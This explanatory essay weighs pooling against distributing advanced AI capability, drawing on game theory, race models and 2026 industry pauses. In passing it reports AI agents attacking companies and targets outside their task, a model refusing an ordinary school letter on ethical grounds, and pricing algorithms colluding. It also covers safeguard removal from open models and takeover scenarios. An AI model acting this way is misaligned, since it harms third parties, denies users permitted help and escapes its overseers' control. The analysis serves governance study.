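# Coordinating the use of advanced AI: should capability be pooled or distributed?

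## The question and the argument for pooling AI capability

One of the basic questions of AI governance is who should be able to run advanced AI systems and who should decide what those systems do. AI capability here means what an AI system can do, together with the computing power needed to run it at scale. At one extreme, everyone who wants such a system has one and directs it as they please. At the other, a single institution runs the systems and some collective procedure decides how to use them. Much of the disagreement is about whether people with very powerful tools and separate aims can still coordinate to reach results that all of them would accept.

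Mati Roy posed the problem as a thought experiment on the discussion forum LessWrong. Suppose it becomes possible, perhaps quite suddenly, to build AI agents that are slightly more capable than a human and slightly cheaper to run than a human is to employ. Suppose also that alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, is fully solved, so each agent takes on whatever values its buyer chooses. Companies sell these agents to anyone. Some may think this unwise, but each has its own reasons to sell, and they cannot all agree not to. Most buyers then give their agent everything they own, and it decides how much to invest, how much to pay out to its owner and how many more copies of itself to run. Owners can now use money to buy intelligence that earns them more money. A buyer might wish that every agent served the combined values of humanity, but chooses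 one that serves private ends because other people's agents do.

Roy sketches three outcomes. In the best, people solve their coordination problems easily and using few resources after the agents arrive, which leads to utopia. In the middle one, coordination stays at today's level, which turns out to be good enough. In the worst, agents find it useful to create subordinate agents with other goals. Each owner does better by allowing this, but when everyone allows it, the subordinate agents take over and kill all humans, starting slightly sooner with the owners who showed restraint. The worst outcome could also happen without a rebellion. Wars could consume the whole surplus, or energy might yield far more computation in a later, colder universe but nobody is willing to wait to use it.

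Roy was not confident of either happier outcome and tentatively concluded that it may be better to keep the intelligence concentrated and find a mechanism for aggregating values to decide its use, because people who have received it separately may never manage to pool it again. Roy compared this to aid for a poor community, where a donor might pay into a common fund instead of giving each resident cash. The underlying issue is a coordination problem, in which choices that make sense for each party leave all of them worse off than a joint choice would.

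### What can be shared and what can be held

"Sharing AI" can mean sharing the capability itself, the income it earns, access to its services, or the right to decide how it is used. An arrangement can share any one of these without sharing the others.

AI capability is distributed when many people, firms or states can each run it for their own ends. Open-weight models distribute capability because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with enough computing power can run and alter. Capability is concentrated when only a few actors can run or direct it, whoever they answer to. Pooled capability is concentrated capability for which a procedure accountable to many people determines the use.

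If a company's chief executive alone decides which models to release, the company has concentrated AI capability but not pooled it. The company could move towards pooling while leaving its servers where they are. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) suggests that a developer could convene a representative assembly every quarter to update the principles its models follow, with members drawn by lot and paid for their time. Ovadya fears both "autocratic centralization", in which corporations or authoritarian states control powerful AI unilaterally, and "ungovernable decentralization", in which everyone has unrestricted access to it, and he proposes combining democratic forms of centralization and decentralization instead.

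Wealth, too, can be shared without sharing capability. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, writes in *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) that teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, received a $50,000 bonus that year from the extra tax revenue from a data center Meta is building there. The bonus gave them no say over what the data center computes. A year earlier, in *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg objected to a worldwide version of this arrangement, in which central systems do all valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output".

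Giving people access to AI is different from giving them the capability itself. Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled service and never receive its parameters, so the provider can change the terms, raise the price or cut them off. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), describes a choice between power held by a few companies and decentralized power held by people, and commits OpenAI to the latter. As the news site The Decoder pointed out, the alternative he offers is access rather than a field of competing providers. OpenAI can supply access to everyone while remaining a central provider. Altman treats decision rights as a separate matter and wants democratic processes, not AI labs alone, to settle key decisions about AI.

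Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can control the others. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) asks whether human values could survive in such a world when the competitors are AIs. Pooling does not require a singleton, since a group of states could pool their capability and still face rivals outside the group. A singleton may also involve no pooling, as in a world dictatorship, which Bostrom includes as an example alongside a democratic world republic.

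### Five premises

Roy's conclusion is compressed. Spelled out, it depends on five claims, and the argument can fail at any of them.

1. Separate users reach results they would jointly reject. Bostrom supplies candidates: arms races, a rush into space that burns up common resources, evolutionary pressures that lead somewhere nobody wants to go, and a single state or group that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else.

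2. They cannot repair this by agreement or taxation afterwards. People escape coordination problems all the time, through treaties, taxes and courts. The pooling argument needs these remedies to come too late or prove too weak once capable agents serve separate owners. A government that can still tax and regulate every owner has little need to hold the agents itself.

3. Distribution is harder to undo than pooling. Nobody can "unrelease" an open system, as Ovadya puts it, whereas the holders of a pool can always hand capability out later. If it is unclear which arrangement is better, that asymmetry favours holding on for now.

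4. Those who hold the pool will not seize it. Whoever operates the machines must go on obeying the collective procedure even when the machines would let them ignore it.

5. An acceptable procedure can decide its use. Value aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's values or preferences into one decision, such as a vote, a citizens' assembly or a bargain. It has to work among people who disagree deeply, and someone has to settle whose values count in the first place.

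These claims are not fully independent. A pool is easy to undo only if its holders are willing to give up control, so the case for waiting depends on their good faith as much as on any technical fact about published parameters. That good faith depends on more than their character. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that neither concentrated nor diffused capability is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on accountability, institutional constraints and whether people can contest decisions. It adds that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, so anyone predicting one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Predictions that distribution will end badly need the same kind of explanation.

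If coordination is as hard as the argument for pooling requires, setting up the pool would be hard too. The companies in Roy's story cannot agree to keep their agents off the market, and a pool would require them to agree to that and much more. The best reply is that only a handful of developers and governments have to agree before release, while millions or billions of owners have to agree after it. Proposals for a single project rely on this difference, and one of them, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), describes the added concentration as a move from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The reply has some force, but the handful also have the strongest reasons to race each other, and those reasons remain even though the parties are few.

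A separate argument for restricting capability is that wide access lets even a single malicious user do harm that defences cannot match. This argument does not depend on whether well-meaning owners can coordinate. Ovadya notes that people have already retrained some of the most powerful open models to get round their safeguards, and he concludes that one actor could do irreversible damage to the whole planet. Altman wants AI in as many hands as possible, but he accepts part of the worry. He writes that very capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that society would then need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. If such countermeasures do not arrive in time, the risk of misuse is a reason to keep dangerous capability away from most people. It does not settle who should have that capability instead, and restricting it to a secretive company or a police state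 could satisfy the argument. The case for pooling also requires trustworthy holders and an acceptable procedure.

### The case for wide distribution

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay argues the opposite side at length, starting with a point about power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong on the merits, whereas if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, because today's litigants are so unequal in skill and money. Likewise, a single firm with superintelligence would outcompete all the others. His general claim is that people and institutions with competing interests check one another, and that no one should count on an unchecked power to stay benevolent. On this view, the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound.

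Bostrom makes this point most sharply, although he thinks a good singleton would solve problems that perhaps nothing else can. When one state among many goes wrong, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and reformers can copy better-run societies nearby. A bad singleton would face none of these checks because no society would exist outside its control. "All the eggs are in one basket", he writes, and surveillance and other security technologies might make its rule permanent.

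Distribution may also strengthen defenders. Zuckerberg argues that one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had that ability, people would use it to find and fix the flaws in their own systems. He cites Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, which relied on openly available models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. He adds that police and armed forces would keep an edge because they can run the same models on more computing power. He is more cautious about biological weapons and would put the main controls on physical materials. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related programme in 2023. According to the newsletter Import AI (2023), he wanted to build resilience against physical and informational threats, and against centralization itself, without treating central control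 as the default answer to every danger.

People also differ over what a good life is, and Zuckerberg concludes that any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others'. As a small example, he says that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if the institution that trains a model builds in one framework of values before anyone else can adapt it, the result is a "values chokepoint" and uniform outputs that serve particular communities poorly. The paper prefers a layer of intermediary institutions that adapt models for different users. These arguments bear on the hope for an acceptable procedure, because even a fair vote on how everyone should live may be worse than no vote.

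PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, rightly objected that Zuckerberg compares one person's monopoly with universal possession and skips the case in which access is broad but unequal. That is the likely outcome, since Meta plans free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. The richer litigant would still have the better lawyer. Meta also mostly promises access to its own services rather than open models. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg's 2025 letter pointed to fewer open releases as models approached superintelligence, and in his 2026 essay he commits only to releasing "some" open models soon.

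Zuckerberg's essay also concedes that a system that improves itself might get a hundred times more intelligence from each unit of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. This is close to Roy's loop between money and intelligence. Zuckerberg answers that Meta, other leading labs and cloud companies must build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the large majority of it to people's own goals. That requires rivals to show restraint in a race, and according to the pooling argument, they will not manage that kind of cooperation.

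### If alignment is not solved

Roy's agents do what their buyers want. Real systems are less dependable. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the disagreement among experts to whether AI systems will do what their operators want. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power, and assumes that its operators can control it. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of it. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Taxes and treaties would then presumably still work, and the pooling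 argument could no longer rest on the claim that separate users cannot repair the damage later.

If the extinction doctrine is right, the choice between pooling and distribution matters much less, because the system will not carry out an assembly's decisions or a private owner's instructions. Pooling makes everything depend on one system, while distribution increases the number of systems that might escape. Rival AIs might check one another, as Zuckerberg hopes, but they could do that without serving their owners. The choice would then matter mainly because it affects whether the holders can stop. A few holders can agree to halt more easily than a billion can, provided they recognise the danger and are willing to give up their advantage.

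Zuckerberg thinks distribution itself will force a solution to alignment. People will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, he argues, so by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, the agents will be aligned with individuals' interests. This inference is weak because wide adoption would show only that people trust their agents, and people can trust a system that misleads them or one that behaves well only while little is at stake. Roy's own worst case shows another gap. In it, perfectly aligned agents create subordinates with different goals because doing so is advantageous, and the buyers' values are lost after one generation.

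## How separate users of AI can end up worse off together

How hard it is for Roy's buyers to coordinate depends on what each would do if the others chose agents that served shared values. Buyers who would do the same need only some reassurance that the others will too, but reassurance won't sway those who would keep a private agent regardless.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each kind of buyer. Suppose two owners each have an AI that does exactly what its owner wants, and each decides whether their AI will serve shared values or private ends. The buyer who needs reassurance is in an assurance game, or stag hunt, while the buyer who would keep a private agent regardless is in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the first owner's payoffs, and the second owner's mirror them.

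| First owner's AI serves | Second owner's AI serves | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Shared values | 3 | 4 |
| Private ends | Shared values | 4 | 3 |
| Shared values | Private ends | 0 | 0 |
| Private ends | Private ends | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an owner gets more by choosing private ends, whatever the other owner does. The owner gets 4 instead of 3 if the other chooses shared values, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the other owner chooses shared values, the average payoff is 3*p* for shared values and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, for private ends. The difference is 1 whatever the value of *p*, so learning that the other owner is trustworthy doesn't change which choice is better for the owner. Both owners therefore choose private ends and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had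 chosen shared values.

The two owners need something that changes the payoffs, such as a contract under which anyone whose AI serves private ends pays 2 to the other owner. A lone defector would keep 2, a lone cooperator would receive 2, and the payments would cancel out if both defected. Each owner would then do better by choosing shared values, whatever the other did, provided that someone could enforce the contract.

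In the assurance game, if *p* is the probability that the other owner's AI serves shared values, serving shared values yields 4*p* on average and serving private ends yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* exceeds one half. Once both AIs serve shared values, neither owner gains by switching, so the arrangement needs no penalties. But if each owner expects the other to defect, neither has reason to cooperate. Evidence of cooperation helps, such as a chance to inspect how the other AI is set up, or a first move that an owner cannot reverse. A bare promise is weak evidence because an owner who plans to defect would make the same promise, since defecting yields 3 if the other cooperates and only 1 otherwise.

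As the number of owners grows, each finds it harder to be confident that all the others will cooperate. If a single defector would ruin the shared result and owners choose independently, an owner facing ten others must think each is at least 93% likely to cooperate to expect about an even chance that all of them will. With a thousand others, the figure is 99.93%. This is the worst case, because many shared results can survive some defectors.

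The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in whether an owner would rather be the sole defector or live in a world where every AI serves shared values. Roy's buyer, who chooses private ends because others do, seems to be playing the assurance game. But Roy's loop between money and intelligence makes the situation more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone defector's early lead would compound and make defecting alone more attractive.

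### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Real groups of AI agents have more players and less tidy payoffs than these two games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such groups by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to fit their actions together. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could be improved for one agent without making any other worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a common resource. When both AIs serve private ends in either game, the result is conflict in this sense. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically secret and harmful to someone else.

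Hammond and colleagues showed that AI systems with a common goal can still fail to coordinate. They trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. A vision model described each scene, and the two models chose their actions. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models were weak by current standards and had no chance to agree on a side beforehand. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. They do not expect conflict to become rarer in the same way, because it arises from the agents' incentives, and greater capability could make it worse.

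Collusion complicates the case for pooling, because the harm comes from separate owners cooperating. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. The algorithms had apparently learned to keep prices high, at drivers' expense. A pool accountable only to its members could do the same on a larger scale.

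### Language models in social dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in *CoopEval* on four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination, collecting more than 50,000 decisions. They scored the results from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. They then added arrangements that might help the models cooperate.

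| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | The models play once | 7% |
| Reputation | Each round brings a new partner, whose record is visible | 23% to 32% |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediation | Players may hand their choice to a mediator with a published plan | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

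Without help, the recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The models were told to care only about points, so the results are evidence of how faithful agents of selfish owners would behave. They are much weaker evidence of how a model would act for an owner who gave it kinder instructions.

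Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users abandon agents that score badly and adopt those that score well. With no arrangement in place, the share of the gain fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99% or more. Competition between agents therefore made outcomes worse or better depending on the rules, which suggests that selection among selfish AIs does not always drive out cooperation.

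Repetition works by turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and an 80% chance of another round after each one, owners play five rounds on average. Suppose each owner either always serves private ends (a defector) or serves shared values until the other defects (a cooperator). Two cooperators then get an average of 15 each, and two defectors get 5 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 8, and the cooperator gets 4. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if the chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds one in eight. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that mediation, contracts and enough repetition can each sustain cooperation among purely selfish players, but that universal defection remains a stable outcome.

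Reputation did worst, and it is the arrangement that most resembles a world of billions of owners whose agents mostly meet strangers. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. More detailed records slightly reduced cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also links longer recall to weaker cooperative intentions. That study tested seven models by having two or three copies of the same model play repeated dilemmas, and told them that another round was very likely (for example, 99%). These results suggest that a public record of everyone's conduct may not be enough to sustain cooperation in a large society of AI agents, at least with models like these.

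The figure for contracts also needs some caution, because accepted contracts always took effect in the experiment, whereas in practice someone has to find out who broke the agreement and collect the money. The stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, was easier, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still regularly missed the better outcome. Contracts were the only arrangement that failed to solve the problem for the two weakest models, possibly because the contracts were too complicated for them.

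### Why obedient AIs can fail to strike a deal

Both games offer only one way to cooperate, but most real disputes have many possible agreements, and each side prefers a different one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that such negotiations could fail catastrophically even if every AI did what its owner wanted and bargained better than any human. It draws an analogy to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe yet came close to one, and suggests that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would not have been certain to avoid it.

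Private information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose an AI is selling a licence that costs its owner nothing to grant. The buyer values the licence at either 10 or 4, and the seller's AI thinks the two equally likely. Asking for 10 earns 5 on average, while asking for 4 earns 4, so the AI asks for 10. Half the time, the buyer values the licence at only 4 and refuses, so both sides miss a deal that could have benefited them. A more intelligent seller with the same information would also ask for 10. The buyer can't fix this by claiming to value the licence at 4, because a buyer who values it at 10 would make the same claim.

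AI systems might be able to avoid this problem in ways that people can't. Hammond and colleagues discuss programs that could disclose private facts in a form others can check, or credibly commit to deleting what they learn. Most of this work is still theoretical.

Even an agreement that suits both sides today can fail if one expects the other to break it later. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that Germany entered the First World War partly because it feared Russia's growing power, and that Russia had no credible way to promise restraint. Better ways to make binding commitments would help, but they also make threats more credible. The Soviet Union built "Dead Hand" to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. An AI that cannot back down might deter an attack or carry out a threat because of a false alarm.

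AIs can also fail to agree because they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose one plan gives two owners 5 and 2, another gives them 3 each, and failure to agree gives them nothing. An AI that seeks the largest total will insist on the first plan, and one that seeks equality will insist on the second. Either could give way, but others can exploit a bargainer known to accept anything, which is a reason to build agents that reject offers they consider unfair. Different beliefs can also prevent agreement, as when one AI makes a threat it considers credible and the other thinks it is a bluff.

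More capable AIs may still fail to agree on a common standard of fairness, because each candidate standard favours one side and choosing between them is another bargain that can fail in the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that developers should agree on compatible rules early, before they know whom each rule will favour. Once everyone follows the same rule, nobody gains by departing from it alone, so the agreement needs little outside enforcement.

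The evidence that independently trained AIs would clash in this way is suggestive at best. The article cites experiments in which one person offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the offer is refused. Average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. Other studies mostly find that people cooperate less with players from another culture than with players from their own, though the article notes that distrust of strangers could explain this. AI systems trained on much the same human writing may also differ less than those societies do.

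Developers could also build one joint system, which would remove bargaining between AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk tentatively prefers this, for reasons close to the argument for pooling. But a joint system would still have to accommodate its owners' disagreements and, according to the article, would probably cost more to govern than a set of compatible systems. Its author knew of no real case in which parties had merged their projects specifically to solve a coordination problem, since they usually agree on standards instead.

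### Trade, deterrence and cheaper agreements

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, favours directing artificial general intelligence towards a compromise that responds to everyone's values. A commenter on the post doubted that anything so centralised was needed. The commenter argued that war is so costly that even expansionist neighbours nearly always do better by compromising, that criminal and civil law deter smaller conflicts, and that trade already combines people's preferences in fine detail. The commenter also argued that AI companies normally adapt general models for many uses rather than sell agents with a grand moral plan, and that customers would avoid a model that kept setting their instructions aside to pursue its own moral vision.

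The point about tools is a good objection to the idea that some executive will choose the values for "the" AI. It is a weaker objection to the prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs are the same whether owners have moral agents or obedient tools. The commenter also accepts the logic of that game: taking other people's behaviour as given, an individual does best with an AI that pursues that individual's own aims.

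Deterrence and law are more promising because they supply the missing penalty. If a lone defector expects to lose more than 1 through retaliation, it no longer gains by defecting. This works for an invasion or a broken contract, where the victim can identify the culprit and respond, but it works badly when each owner does a little damage to something nobody owns. War harms both sides, which gives them a reason to settle but doesn't guarantee that they will. In the licence example, failure to agree harmed both sides and still happened half the time.

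Trade has a similar limit, because it can move a resource to whoever will pay most for it but weights people's preferences by their wealth. The commenter recognised this and suggested redistribution, along with collective decisions where wealth doesn't match moral importance. John agreed that trade combines preferences well, particularly under economic equality. But such equality is a large assumption if wealth compounds as it does in Roy's story.

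Others hope that AI will solve many of these problems by making agreements easier to reach. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often bargain their way out of harming one another when the costs of bargaining are low. *The Coasean Singularity* predicts that AI agents that search, negotiate and trade for their users will dramatically reduce the cost of using markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funder, expects the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements to collapse. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, presents decentralised bargaining as part of a positive vision for life with advanced AI.

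In the assurance game, this could solve nearly the whole problem. Agents could gather pledges from thousands of owners, each binding only if the others sign, and check that every AI is set up as its owner claims. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement is worth 2 to each owner, so they won't negotiate if doing so costs each of them more than 2. Cheap AI negotiators would make an agreement worthwhile, but each owner would still gain 1 by breaking it. Whether the agreement holds then depends on enforcement getting cheaper too, as Obadia hopes it will.

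Making transactions easier can also make it easier to behave badly. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Today the effort of making the calls stops most people. If everyone had such an assistant, restaurants would presumably start charging deposits, and diners would be slightly worse off. Deposits are an obvious remedy for this trivial harm, but other harms may have no similar remedy.

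Inequality between agents is the harder problem. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog, which published Krier's essay, objected that someone with a stronger agent could cheat the payment system or bribe the enforcer, and that the rich would have the better agents. In a December 2025 keynote, Millidge was more hopeful about competition among many AIs, since groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who do not, but he said this requires roughly equal power. He also noted that the leader could be stronger than any single rival but weaker than all of them together, so a coalition might still restrain it.

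Such a coalition would have to catch the leader's violations often enough to deter them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 2 deters an owner only if the chance of paying it is greater than one half. An owner whose AI can hide most violations will ignore the fine, and a larger fine will not help if the owner can refuse to pay. The enforcer would probably need AI capability comparable to that of the strongest agents it polices.

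## Why developers and states deploy faster than they would choose jointly

Pooling would be easiest to arrange before release, while only a handful of developers and governments have to agree. But those few face a dilemma that writers on AI strategy call the deployment problem. If a developer is close to building an extremely powerful system but can't be sure it is safe, deploying it hastily could cause a global catastrophe, while waiting gives someone less careful time to deploy a dangerous system first. Even a developer that builds a system that is both powerful and safe must decide what to do about others still working on dangerous ones.

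A developer that cares only about avoiding disaster could still decide to hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster now and would have a 2% chance after another year of work. The developer believes that its rival's system has a 30% chance of causing one, and that deploying first would keep that system out of use. If *q* is the chance that the rival deploys during the year, the risk from waiting is 30*q* + 2(1 − *q*) per cent. This exceeds 10% when *q* is above about 29%, so the developer deploys now if it thinks the rival is at least that likely to deploy. But the rival may be just as careful, with a system that also carries a 10% risk, and may likewise believe that the developer's system carries a 30% risk. If both knew the truth, neither would find waiting riskier than deploying.

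A careful developer that gets a safe system first could use it to speed up safety research, patch security holes before attackers find them and demonstrate the dangers to sceptical rivals. It could also publish its safety techniques while guarding its model's parameters from thieves, offer its rivals mutual inspections, and help governments find and stop dangerous projects. Developers have little commercial incentive to take most of these steps, and the steps work only if careful developers are together strong enough to contain careless ones. Careful developers therefore have to keep up in a race they would like to slow. A product can also be safe enough to sell long before it is safe enough to be given real power, and developers may misjudge their own systems because training can remove the bad behaviour that testers see while leaving a system that would misbehave if it had that power.

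### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to hurry as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

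Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team trims its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the amount it trimmed divided by µ, and winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing. But trimming also raises the risk of disaster in the 1 in *n* cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Two fully hostile teams with µ = 1 therefore choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

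If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it may have to sacrifice safety. The runner-up could overtake it by dropping enough precautions. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the runner-up, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*. Under full hostility (*e* = 1), its safety equals its lead. If µ is also 1, the leader's average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

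Armstrong and colleagues plotted their results, but their formulas also give exact figures. The table uses µ = 1, which means that the most ground a team can gain by dropping every precaution equals the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
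| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility make the race more dangerous, as expected. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to stay competitive, and a strong team that sees a close rival does the same. But secrecy isn't always safer than openness, because when hostility is at half its maximum, teams are safer if they know every team's capability than if each knows only its own.

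The risk also depends on the technology. If µ rises to 10, skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, and the risk under full hostility and full knowledge falls to 10% for two teams and 22% for five. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is lower with five teams (0.5%) than with two (1.3%), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging groups to merge is usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams, though a merged project would concentrate power.

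These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that one winner takes everything at a single moment. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, arguing that AI has its impact only as people turn new methods into applications and spread them through the economy, and that each stage can only go so fast. If so, a team loses less by coming second, which amounts to a lower *e*, and has less reason to skip precautions. This argument is weaker if AI systems speed up the building of their successors, because a short lead could then grow.

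*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) qualifies the model by describing a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. Suppose deployment would bring gains of 10 to the developer and 10 to everyone else, while a disaster would bring losses of 100 to the developer and 900 to everyone else. The developer deploys if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 2%. Safety research that cuts the chance from 12% to 6% would then make matters worse, because the developer would release a system it had previously held back. This can happen even without a rival, so slowing the race would not solve the problem unless developers were also held responsible for harm to others.

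### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the race model behaves similarly when it knows its rivals' strength, since it can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

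By September, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first proposal. The others depended on rivals and governments, and Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

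Rivals of Anthropic's CEO quickly agreed with his proposal to slow down but were slower to commit to it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal and that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

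OpenAI did stop some of its own work that month. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, recalled pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They did not say how long the pause lasted. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Both decisions bound only OpenAI, which could reverse them whenever it chose.

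The White House accord of 29 September covered more companies but did not require any of them to slow down. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary agreement. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not set up a common auditor or choose a single testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. A signatory that stopped complying would break no law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

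Anthropic went further on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, a six-week delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI for research on future models. It is using the time to move engineers into safety and security work and to protect its model parameters from theft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will recover some of the lost time.

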